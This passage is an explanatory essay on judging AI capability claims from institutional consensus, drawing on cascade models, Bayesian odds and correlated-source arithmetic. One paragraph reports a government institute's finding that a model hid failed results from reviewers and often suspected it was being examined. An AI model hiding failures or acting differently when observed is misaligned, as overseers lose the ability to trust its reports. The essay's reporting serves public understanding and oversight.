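# Judging AI capability claims when governments and investors all act as if they are true

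## What does it mean to act as if a claim about AI is true?

Governments, banks and technology companies now make many decisions that would make little sense unless artificial intelligence (AI) could do certain things, or soon would. Onlookers often treat these decisions as evidence that the claims about AI are true, because so many well-informed parties seem unlikely to commit so much to a false claim. Whether that inference holds depends on how the parties came to agree. If twenty institutions each tried an AI system and liked what they found, their agreement is strong evidence, but it is hardly better than one opinion if nineteen of them just followed the first. Economists have studied this problem in financial markets, and philosophers have studied it in work on testimony, which asks what people may conclude from what others tell them.

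A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it earns or what its maker is worth. An institutional consensus exists when most governments, firms and investors act in ways that would make sense if a claim were true, whatever they privately believe. People can sensibly act on something they think is improbable, just as most homeowners who buy fire insurance do not expect a fire.

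### The commitments of 2026

Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have together promised to spend more than $3 trillion on data centres, leases, equipment and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported at the end of October in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Future leases make up $1.3 trillion of the total, and some run for 30 years. The total is rough because each company reports its commitments differently and some of the money will go on things other than data centres. Morgan Stanley analysts had reached a similar total by a different method in August. They found $1.1 trillion in data-centre leases that had not yet begun at the same five companies, and $1.7 trillion in other purchase commitments at those companies and the chipmakers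 Nvidia and Broadcom, according to *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026).

Those are promises about later years. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put five technology giants' infrastructure spending for 2026 at as much as $828 billion.

Governments commit themselves in other ways. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an international agreement on AI safety. US President Donald Trump's policy is close to the opposite. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping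 point* (2026), he has dismissed international guardrails and made winning an AI race against China a national priority. Yet both leaders act as though AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful, and in that sense both belong to the consensus.

### Four claims that people run together

"AI works" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for each is different.

1. A model passes a given test. Anyone with access to the model and the test can check this, often within days.
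2. A model does useful work reliably. Checking this takes a trial on real tasks, with a count of the failures and of the hours that people spend catching them.
3. AI will earn enough to repay the investment. This depends on prices, competitors and the dates on which loans fall due, as well as on what the models can do.
4. AI will reach some future level by a date. Nobody can check this before the date arrives, and if the speaker names no date, nobody can ever show it to be false.

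All of these except the claim about repayment are capability claims, and none of the four guarantees that another is true. A model may do well on tests but badly at a job. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, complained in 2025 that the best-known tests measured only a narrow ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions, and were a poor guide to whether AI could fulfil promises such as curing cancer. A model may also do a job well and still lose its owners money.

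Investors seem to draw this last distinction. In late October 2026, fears about AI spending helped wipe $1 trillion from the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. In the same week, Chittum (2026) concluded in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that demand for AI was "hot", based on results from Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than their operations bring in, and a shareholder can worry about that without doubting the models.

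Burnham's statement shows how an institution can act on one claim while others quote it in support of another. Much of the statement was based on a letter of 29 November from the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's body for testing AI models. The institute's leaders wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They were just as unsure whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. This forecast is undated and highly uncertain, but a government can still act on it, because it need not think loss of control is likely to want outside inspectors and prompt reports of accidents.

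The claim lost its hedges as it was repeated. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham read both hedged passages aloud, then told the MPs in plainer terms that "we're at the tipping point" where the technology could start to do significant harm. Two days later, a technology news site ran Faisal's (2026) story under the headline *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, which changed "could" to "is". A reader who saw only the headline might cite the British government as saying that oversight is already failing, when the government had acted on a serious possibility.

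### Learning from what others do

How much, then, should an onlooker's opinion move on learning that an institution has acted? The standard tool is Bayesian updating, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Odds of 1 to 4 on a claim mean one chance that it is true for every four that it is false, which is a probability of 20%. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives the rule in this form:

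posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio measures the observation's strength as evidence, and is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose an onlooker gives odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability, to the claim that a certain model can keep a company's accounts without supervision, and then hears that a bank has bought the model. Suppose 60 in 100 such banks would buy it if the claim were true, and 40 in 100 would buy it even if the claim were false, because their rivals had or because the seller's demonstration impressed the board. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 4, a probability of about 27%.

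Suppose instead the onlooker hears that the bank tried the model on last year's books and it passed. A model that could do the job would pass this trial 90% of the time, and one that could not would pass 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds rise to 9 to 4 and the probability to about 69%. The trial is direct evidence, meaning a test, measurement or checkable result that bears on the capability itself and not on what others think of it. The trial may have cost the bank a thousandth of the purchase price.

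The formula does not include the size of the outlay, so three trillion dollars is strong evidence for a claim only to the extent that companies would have been unlikely to commit that much if the claim were false. The strength of any institutional consensus as evidence depends on the ratio between how likely the consensus would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. This ratio can differ for each of the four claims. The consensus hardly matters for a test result, because one can look up the result. It is often the main evidence an outsider has for a forecast, which is also where the ratio is hardest to estimate.

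A consensus can form around a false claim in several ways. In an information cascade, parties act in turn, and each rationally ignores its private signal (evidence that only it can see, such as its own test of a model) and copies those before it, so others learn nothing new from its action. Herding is the broader term for any convergence of behaviour caused by others' behaviour, whether through learning, career concerns, payoffs or conformity. A bubble is a period in which an asset's price is well above what its expected future income justifies. Herding can contribute to a bubble, but a bubble in AI shares could exist even if every claim about test results were correct.

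### Would the consensus exist anyway?

Some critics answer that it would. In their view, the companies making the claims also profit from them, and policymakers have adopted the claims largely unchanged.

The AI Now Institute calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a human can, "the argument to end all other arguments". It thinks the goal is so large and vague that it takes priority over every other use of money or policy. Firms constantly claim that AGI is close, which the institute considers central to their pitch to investors. It describes the US government under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the "chief enabler", offering investment, executive authority and light regulation. The institute thinks people who warn of catastrophe also help the firms' pitch, because they too describe the systems as all-powerful. To counter the firms' claims,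 it cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

That survey dates from early 2025, before most of the systems now in use, and it concerns a forecast, so it is weak evidence about whether models do useful work today. The result is also a consensus, and its value as evidence depends on how many of the 500 formed the view from their own experiments rather than picking it up from colleagues.

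Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against corporate monopoly, goes further in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, arguing that policymakers who attack the AI industry are "critics, not skeptics" who object to what AI will do to jobs or electricity bills without asking whether those effects will happen. The essay's best evidence is a report that Senator Bernie Sanders released in the autumn of 2025, warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. The key source for the number was ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which Sanders's staff had asked to go through federal job descriptions. Because the estimate came from one of the industry's own products, it had almost no weight as evidence, even though a warning from a hostile senator looks like independent support for the industry's claims.

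One Senate report is not enough to show that policy in general rests on such material, though, and Scherer's case against the technology itself has quickly become outdated. Scherer argues that language models only predict plausible text, so their errors are permanent, and cites a 2025 study in which AI tools made programmers 19% less productive while the programmers believed they had become more productive by about the same amount. The study is a good reason to be wary of users' own reports that AI helps them, but it is out of date as a guide to what models can do now. According to figures that the AI Security Institute passed on to Burnham, AI was leading 26% of the research and development work at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Scherer's financial argument holds up better. Many data centres depend on loans that mature within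 a few years, so there could be a crash even if AI transforms the economy, if it does so more slowly than lenders expect.

The most general version of the charge comes from Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product arrives and buyers find out what it does. "Deep hype" is a long-term pattern of overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, set in a future so distant and undefined that almost nobody can check the promises now, while attention and investment continue. This is a serious objection to treating investors' faith as evidence. If no result that could arrive this year would count against a promise, their faith in it this year would look much the same whether it was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. But the argument applies only to forecasts, the fourth kind of claim, and mainly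 to those without a date. It also applies to the flat assertion that AGI will never come, which is equally hard to check. And Belsunces Gonçalves works from the statements and documents of AGI's promoters, which are good evidence of what they promised but much weaker evidence of why the governments and investors who heard them acted.

The opposing view is that institutions are acting because they have noticed that the technology has improved. Customers are paying for it, as the October earnings showed. Some of what governments know comes from their own observation. Burnham told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The AI Security Institute tests models itself, and Faisal reports that it found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers and suspected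 in 85% of runs that someone was examining it. Such findings would be hard to explain if officials were only repeating a sales pitch, and they make it less plausible that the consensus would look the same if AI had not improved.

Both accounts can be right about different parts of the same document. The institute had examined the model's behaviour itself, so that part of its letter gives outsiders new evidence. But the letter's figures on how far AI is speeding up AI research came from the companies: Anthropic's 26%, and OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. Treating the companies and the British government as separate sources on that acceleration therefore mostly means counting the companies' claims twice.

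## How can people who reason well copy each other into error?

An institution can have good reason to copy others. A bank that is unsure about a product and sees that other banks have bought it can infer something about what they found when they tried it, and it would be a mistake to ignore that. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this sensible habit can lead a whole group to the wrong answer, even if every member reasons well and the group as a whole has more than enough evidence to get it right. Most later work starts from its model.

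### Three banks and a coin

Suppose many banks must decide, one after another, whether to buy an AI accounting system. Its maker claims the system can keep a company's books without supervision, and everyone initially gives this claim a 50% chance of being true. The price is half of what the system would be worth if it worked, so a bank buys whenever it thinks the claim is more likely true than false.

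Before deciding, each bank runs a small private trial that gives the right answer with probability p, which is above one half and the same for every bank. A mistake in one trial doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. Each bank sees whether the earlier banks bought, but not how their trials went. A bank that finds the two possibilities equally likely decides by tossing a coin.

Bank A decides first, with only its own trial as evidence. It buys if the result is good and declines if it is bad, so anyone who sees its decision can infer the result.

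Bank B knows A's result as well as its own. If the two results agree, B does what A did, and if they disagree, they cancel out and B tosses a coin. So when B follows A, onlookers can infer only that B's trial probably agreed with A's, because B may have followed A on the coin toss.

Now suppose that A and B have both bought, and that Bank C's own trial went badly. C has to ask how likely two purchases would be in each case:

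- If the claim is true, A buys with probability p. B then buys if its own trial goes well, or if it goes badly and the coin favours buying. The chance of two purchases is p(1+p)/2, which is 0.48 when p is 0.6.
- If the claim is false, the same steps give (1−p)(2−p)/2, or 0.28.

The two purchases have a likelihood ratio of 0.48/0.28, or 12/7, and C's own bad result has one of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Multiplying them gives odds of 8 to 7 that the claim is true, a probability of about 53%, so C buys the system even though it failed C's own trial. The same happens whenever a trial's chance of being right, p, is above one half, because the odds are (1+p)/(2−p), which is then above 1.

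C would have bought whether its trial went well or badly, so later banks can't learn anything about that trial from its purchase. Like C, Bank D has only A's and B's purchases and its own trial to go on, so it buys too, as does every bank after it. This is an information cascade, and it may rest on just one good trial and one coin toss. If A and B both decline, every later bank declines for the same reason. If one buys and the other declines, C can tell that their results disagreed, so it decides as if it were first in line.

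The chance that the line settles on the wrong answer follows from these cases. Call it W, and take a claim that is true. The first two banks both decline with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2, which starts a wrong cascade. They split with probability p(1−p), which puts the next bank back at the beginning, where the chance of a wrong cascade is again W. So

W = (1−p)(2−p)/2 + p(1−p)W

and solving for W gives

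W = (1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²)).

By symmetry, W is also the chance that the line ends up buying when the claim is false. The table compares W with the error rates of one bank deciding alone and of a majority vote among 101 banks that decide without seeing each other's choices.

| Each trial is right | One bank alone is wrong | A long line settles on the wrong answer | A majority of 101 independent banks is wrong |
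|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| 60% of the time | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 70% of the time | 30% | 25% | under 0.01% |

When each trial is right 60% of the time, a line of banks of any length does only about three percentage points better than a single bank. If 101 banks had instead voted independently, each on its own equally poor trial, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Cascades also start early, with a 76% chance that one begins after the first two banks and less than one chance in a thousand that ten banks go by without one.

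In this model, a divided vote among banks that decide independently can be far stronger evidence than unanimous purchases by banks that decide in sequence. Bank A's purchase alone should multiply an onlooker's odds by 1.5, and a thousand purchases in a row should multiply them by only about 1.7. If 101 banks had decided independently and split 61 to 40 in favour, the onlooker should multiply the odds by nearly 5,000.

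*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) reaches much the same result from a different set-up. People look for the one correct point among infinitely many, and they earn a reward only if they choose it exactly. Some have no information, and the rest have a tip that is either exactly right or pure noise, but they don't know which. Because a near miss earns nothing, nobody has a reason to compromise between an earlier person's choice and their own tip. People end up, in Banerjee's words, "doing what others are doing rather than using their information".

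### Why one public test can break a cascade

A cascade does not get stronger as more people join it. Purchases after the first few add no information, so the thousandth bank in line has no better reason to buy than Bank C had. Some other pressures to conform do get stronger as more people give in to them. A payment network, for example, becomes more useful as more shops accept it, so a small rise in its fees will not drive them all away.

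Suppose a thousand banks have bought, each with its own trial that is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), and a laboratory then publishes one failed test that is only as accurate as a bank's trial. The purchases had put the odds at 12 to 7 in favour of the claim, and the failed test cuts them to 8 to 7. A bank whose own trial also went badly now puts the odds at 16 to 21 and declines, while a bank whose trial went well still buys. Each bank's decision again depends on its own trial, so later banks can learn from it. Even a test that was right only 54% of the time would have this effect. If the test were right more than 72% of the time, even a bank whose own trial had gone well would decline after the failure.

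A few such tests can greatly improve a crowd's chances of being right. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the odds for people who decide in turn, each with a private signal that is right 75% of the time. Before each decision, there is a small chance that everyone sees an extra public signal of the same quality. With no public signals, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 people, and to 98% with ten.

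A mediocre public test can do harm, however, if it comes out before anyone has acted. Suppose each bank's own trial is right 60% of the time, and every bank starts with the result of a public test that is right 61% of the time. Bank A will follow the public test even if its own trial disagrees, and so will all the others. The whole line is then right 61% of the time, compared with 63% without the test. A first mover who is known to be slightly better informed than the rest has the same effect. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, are said to have voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar.

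The original paper gives two farming examples. Iowa farmers between 1928 and 1941 took an average of nine years to plant hybrid corn after hearing about it, and this delay may have been a cascade of farmers rejecting a good product. In a New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers who planted a hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old corn, but the villagers had decided it tasted worse. Neither case proves a cascade, since farmers who learned only from their own harvests and meals might have behaved the same way. But the New Mexico case does show that a capability claim can be true even when the adoption that seemed to confirm the product's usefulness collapses.

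### When a crowd does learn

The result depends on conditions that real crowds often do not meet. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) later reviewed three decades of work on what happens when economists relax these conditions.

**Finely graded actions.** The banks could only buy or decline. If each could spend any amount, and the best amount rose steadily with its confidence, Bank C would spend a little less after a bad trial than after a good one. Bank D could then work out C's result, and the evidence available to later banks would keep growing. But a limit on spending can bring cascades back. If spending is capped at the best amount for a bank that is 75% confident, every bank above that level spends the same amount, which no longer reveals how its trial went. Adding only a few options doesn't always help either, because sometimes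 everyone settles too soon on an attractive middle option.

**Signals of unbounded strength.** In the model, no trial is ever decisive. An early version of *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 1996) showed that a crowd can settle on the wrong action if and only if the strength of private signals is limited. Without that limit, some bank will eventually get a result clear enough to outweigh everything the others have done, and its decision to act differently will inform every bank after it. When signals are limited, the crowd's actions can never reveal more than two of the strongest possible private signals would, however many people act.

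That result assumes that everyone wants the same thing. In the version published in 2000, Smith and Sørensen found that if people's preferences differ, their actions may stay permanently split, without anyone being able to learn anything clear from them. For example, if some banks care about cost and others about accuracy, an onlooker might expect the same mix of purchases and refusals whether or not the system worked.

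If every bank published its trial result, other banks could use that result even when the bank itself had acted against it. A long enough run of failures would then outweigh two early successes. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that people who can see their predecessors' signals almost surely end up with the right answer, while people who see only their predecessors' actions may not, even though evidence that would correct them exists in both cases.

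A regulator could require the first 101 banks to decide without seeing one another's choices. Each would be right 60% of the time, compared with at most 63% if the banks decided in turn and saw the earlier choices. Every later bank could then follow the majority and be right about 98% of the time. But the first banks have little reason to accept this, because almost all of the benefit goes to later banks.

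### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can watch cascades form because they know what each person has privately seen. The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the classic experiment in 1997. They chose one of two urns at random, each with a different mix of coloured balls. Each of six people in turn privately saw a ball drawn from the chosen urn, then guessed aloud which urn it was. The ball's colour indicated the right urn two times in three.

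Anderson and Holt took their results as good support for the theory, but people did not follow it exactly. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that a cascade formed and lasted to the sixth guess in 64% of the 45 sequences, while the standard theory predicts about 99%. People whose own ball contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. Huck and Oechssler (1999) studied how people reasoned in a similar experiment, described in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than Bayesian updating did.

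Six guesses are too few to show whether a cascade lasts. Goeree and colleagues therefore ran sequences of 20 and 40 people at two Californian universities, paying a dollar for each right guess and ten cents for each wrong one. The ball each person drew matched the right answer five times in nine in some sessions and six times in nine in others. Cascades formed in all 322 sequences, but somebody broke one in 92% of them. In the 40-person sequences with five-in-nine odds, people formed between seven and eight cascades on average, and each lasted about two guesses.

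These breaks carried information, because 84% of the people who broke a cascade had seen a ball that contradicted it. The next cascade was right more than 21% of the time after a wrong one broke, but wrong less than 6% of the time after a right one broke. The crowds therefore tended to correct themselves over time, but slowly, since most wrong cascades that broke came back with the same wrong answer. Better signals made cascades far more stable. In one extra session, where a ball indicated the right answer three times in four, nobody broke the cascade in 28 of 30 sequences.

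Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments and concluded that people copy each other too little. Most players stuck with their own private signal when following the others was the better bet. In an earlier version of the study, players in these situations earned 53% of what was possible, only slightly more than they would have earned by guessing. The average player gave up a private signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. To be right as often as possible, players would have needed to give it up at anything above even odds.

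The size of this bias is in dispute. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from samples, although the players had been told the true accuracy. Samples vary by chance, so players who reasoned correctly could look mistaken. When the three economists used the true accuracy, with 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, the bias was smaller but still there. When it was best to follow others, people did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and they earned 87% of what they could have. In a further experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the three economists found almost no bias.

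This evidence weakens the simple cascade story, in which a couple of early movers permanently determine what everyone else believes. People give their own evidence more weight than the theory assumes, which helps the crowd, because each person who acts on a private signal reveals it to those who come later. A more realistic worry is that a crowd will hold a wrong view for some time and correct it slowly. The experiments also differ from institutional life, because the players knew exactly how accurate everyone's signal was and each signal was drawn independently. A government that sees ten companies buy an AI system doesn't know how good their tests were, or whether they ran any.

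### Do AI institutions fit the model?

Companies announce their data centres and ministers announce their committees, but many of the tests and internal arguments behind these decisions stay private. Onlookers also see purchases more easily than refusals. A bank that signs a contract with an AI company may issue a press release, but one that tries the system and decides against it will probably say nothing. *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, reports a laboratory experiment with this asymmetry, in which people saw how many others had invested but not how many had declined. Three known purchases are much weaker evidence that the system works if thirty banks ran trials than if only three did, and an onlooker often cannot tell how many did.

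In other ways the fit is poor. Companies can vary how much they invest in AI, so a company can reveal a small loss of confidence by building four data centres instead of the five it had planned. Others should therefore be able to keep learning from what companies spend, unless the companies are already spending as much as they can borrow or build. In that case, the amount may be as uninformative as the capped spending described above. Governments' actions often reveal less, because a new committee or a signature on an agreement looks much the same whether a government is nearly certain or merely worried.

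Institutions can also change their minds, whereas each bank in the model decides only once. A company that buys an AI system sees within months whether its staff use it and how often it fails, and it can cancel the contract. This should fairly quickly correct a false belief about how much useful work AI can do. A 30-year lease is harder to back out of, but a company that is stuck with its old leases can still decline to sign new ones.

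Some institutions run their own tests. The findings published by Britain's AI Security Institute come close to the kind of public test that breaks a cascade. Private firms can run trials too, though they have less reason to pay for one once they have seen what their rivals did. In *Information Choice in a Social Learning Experiment*, Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019) had people choose between a private signal and a look at earlier guesses, and found that some chose more rationally than others. Firms may differ in the same way, so it would be wrong to assume either that every buyer has tested what it bought or that none has.

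The danger of a cascade therefore depends on the claim. It is low for a claim that a model passes a given test, because outsiders can check it. It is moderate for a claim that a model does useful work, because buyers get strong evidence of their own and can act on it. It is much higher for a forecast that AI will reach some level by 2030. Nobody can test such a forecast yet, so all the private signals are weak, and an institution may reasonably give more weight to what a dozen others are doing than to its own analysts. The same is true of confident predictions that AI will stall. In the model, institutions are exactly as likely to cascade into rejecting a true claim as into buying on a false one.

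Even for forecasts, a cascade is only one possible explanation of agreement. Institutions may rely on the same sources, managers may fear that disagreeing will hurt their careers, and investors face prices that rise as others buy. The clearest sign of a cascade would be a bank that bought a system despite a failed trial because other banks had bought it. Outsiders seldom see records of such decisions, but they can sometimes see whether an institution changes its plans after its own test. A bank that halves its order after a poor trial still gives others new information. If it would have placed the same order whatever the trial found, others can't learn from the order whether the system works.

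## How much is agreement worth when many institutions share a source?

Twenty ministries may agree about an AI model because they all read the same report. Unlike the banks in a cascade, which suppress their own evidence, these ministries never had any. An onlooker may still learn little more from their agreement than from the report itself.

### The jury theorem and its weak point

The argument for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who proved the jury theorem in 1785. Suppose each member of a jury has the same probability, p, of being right, p is above one half, and one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority is then right more often than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If p is 0.6, three jurors are all right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the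 time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 jurors, the majority is right about 98% of the time, as it was for the banks that decided alone. If p is below one half, the majority of a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

The result depends heavily on independence. If 101 people all repeat one report that is right 60% of the time, their majority is also right 60% of the time. If they repeat the report on half of all questions and judge the other half for themselves, the majority is right about 79% of the time, and adding more people cannot raise that above 80%.

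Averages of numerical estimates behave similarly. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites 1978 work by Hogarth showing that an average's accuracy depends on both how expert the panel is and how independent its members' errors are. A less expert panel can therefore be more accurate than a better-informed one whose members make the same mistakes.

### How many opinions are there really?

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective number of sources. Suppose n forecasters estimate the same quantity, such as the year in which AI will be able to do a certain job. Their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated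 and 1 if they are identical. The effective number of sources is then

n / (1 + (n−1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average would scatter around the truth. If one estimate has variance v, the average of m independent estimates has variance v/m. The average of n correlated estimates has variance v(1 + (n−1)r)/n. Setting these two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

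With 50 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 50/25.5, or 1.96. Fifty opinions carry about as much information as two.

| Correlation between errors | 10 opinions are worth | 50 opinions are worth | 1,000 opinions are worth | Limit, however many join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

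As more forecasters join, the effective number of independent forecasters approaches a limit of 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. Each forecaster's error can be treated as the sum of a shared part, perhaps because they all read the same report, and an individual part. With more forecasters, the individual errors cancel out, but the shared error stays the same size. When r is 0.5, a 51st forecaster of the same kind raises the effective number by less than 0.001, while one whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it by 1.

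This formula is easy to misuse. The correlation is between errors, and people can agree very often without sharing any errors. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met or read the same things. Estimating r requires a record of past mistakes, which rarely exists for a new claim about AI, so the 0.5 above is only an illustration. A low effective number also doesn't mean the shared opinion is wrong. Patients should still believe fifty doctors who rely on one large, careful clinical trial, even though those doctors may count as little more than one source.

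### People count the same evidence twice

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people allow for shared sources when they know exactly how those sources overlap. Participants at the University of Bonn, mostly students, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for closer estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages: of A and B, of A and C, and of A and D.

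In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0. The first group saw those numbers, and the second saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Anyone in the second group could recover the original numbers with simple arithmetic, and the best answer for both groups was the average of the originals, 7.75. Averaging the four numbers shown to the second group gives 9.88, which is too high because A's 12 is included in all of them. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

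The groups differed significantly in nine out of ten rounds. Double-counting cost participants about €2.70 each, almost half of what people typically earned beyond the fee for turning up. It made their answers follow computer A too closely, whether A was right or wrong, but did not push them up or down on average. In the round above, where the true number was 10, the mistake brought answers closer to the truth.

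Enke and Zimmermann estimated how common the mistake was by fitting a statistical model with two types of people to data from the 94 participants who had seen correlated numbers. In that model, about 17% were close to fully rational and 83% ignored most of the correlation. The split depends on the model used. With three types, 14% were close to rational, 69% ignored most of the correlation, and the rest were erratic. The error was also much smaller in some variants of the experiment, so the 83% figure does not apply in every setting.

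When the experimenters tripled the pay, people took longer over the problem but made the same mistake, so laziness doesn't seem to explain it. The arithmetic wasn't too hard either. The error disappeared when there were only two computers and one average, but it returned when people saw more messages based on the same two computers, even though the calculation was no harder. The error shrank greatly when people did some rounds with shared sources and some without, which drew their attention to the difference. Readers of AI news get no such prompt, and an article based on a company's briefing may look much like one based on the reporter's own tests.

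Eyster and Rabin (2010) modeled people who make this mistake one after another. Each person knows that the others act on evidence, but forgets that they also learned from the people before them. If 100 diners in turn choose the same restaurant, a rational observer may infer only two good private tips, while a naive observer infers 100.

Suppose four agencies assess a model in turn, starting from even odds, and each publishes its odds that a capability claim is true. The first has evidence that favours the claim by 3 to 1. The other three each have evidence that is 2 to 1 against it. All the evidence combined is 8 to 3 against the claim. But the second agency combines the first agency's 3 to 1 with its own evidence and publishes 3 to 2 in favour. The third treats both published figures as independent evidence, adds its own, and publishes 9 to 4 in favour. The fourth does the same with all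 three published figures and publishes about 5 to 1 in favour, having counted the first agency's evidence four times.

*E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) repairs a gap in one of the original proofs and gives the general formula, in which the weight on the first person's evidence doubles with each later person. The third person counts it twice, the fourth four times and the tenth 256 times. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, 11% of crowds became completely certain of the wrong answer, although each person's published belief was precise enough for rational people to reach the right one. This is more worrying than the standard cascade, where people who copy each other know they have little evidence.

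Eyster and Rabin warn that total naivety is an extreme assumption that leads to some wrong predictions. Real people fall somewhere between their diners and perfect reasoners. But Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) think it is unrealistic to expect anyone who sees all their neighbours pick the same restaurant, stock or drug to account fully for imitation.

### Does a follower's agreement add anything?

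Philosophers disagree about how far to discount agreement that comes from a shared source. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks what a novice should conclude when many experts side with one of two rivals. Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. The disciples are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs, but hearing from them gives no further reason to accept those beliefs. The same goes for a rumour heard from four people who all picked it up uncritically from one source.

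Goldman's argument uses likelihood ratios. Suppose a leader has endorsed a claim and a follower then agrees. The follower's agreement should multiply an onlooker's odds by

P(follower agrees, if the claim is true) / P(follower agrees, if the claim is false),

where both probabilities take the leader's endorsement as given. For a disciple, both are 1, so the odds don't move. They don't move either if the disciple sometimes rebels, as long as the rebellions are no more common when the guru is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

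The philosopher David Coady rejects the general principle that opinions must be independent to count. *When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) says that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption and defends, with qualifications, siding with the view that more experts hold. Coady's later book bases this on "meta-expertise", the ability to recognise who knows a subject. *What to Believe Now* (Alexandra, 2014), a review of that book, finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they are good judges of which colleagues to trust, so their choice is evidence for that view.

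Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013. In her view, a sensible person who relies on a source watches for signs that it is wrong and compares its claims with what else they know. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, illustrates the point with two experts who may both believe a claim because they read the same new book. Each has judged the book with an expert's knowledge, so a novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears from either alone.

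These positions are closer than they look. Goldman accepts that a follower adds evidence by checking the leader's reasoning for flaws and finding none. Barnett gives the example of a student, Chad, who copies an answer from his reliable classmate Beth. Chad's answer adds no evidence for someone who has seen Beth's if he copies it blindly, but it does if he checks her work and would catch half of her mistakes, because he might then have disagreed. Goldman's formula covers both cases, and only the chance that Chad disagrees differs between them.

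| What the follower does with a claim the leader has endorsed | Agrees if it is true | Agrees if it is false | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it blindly | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Rolls a die, and copies it unless the die shows six | 83% | 83% | 1 |
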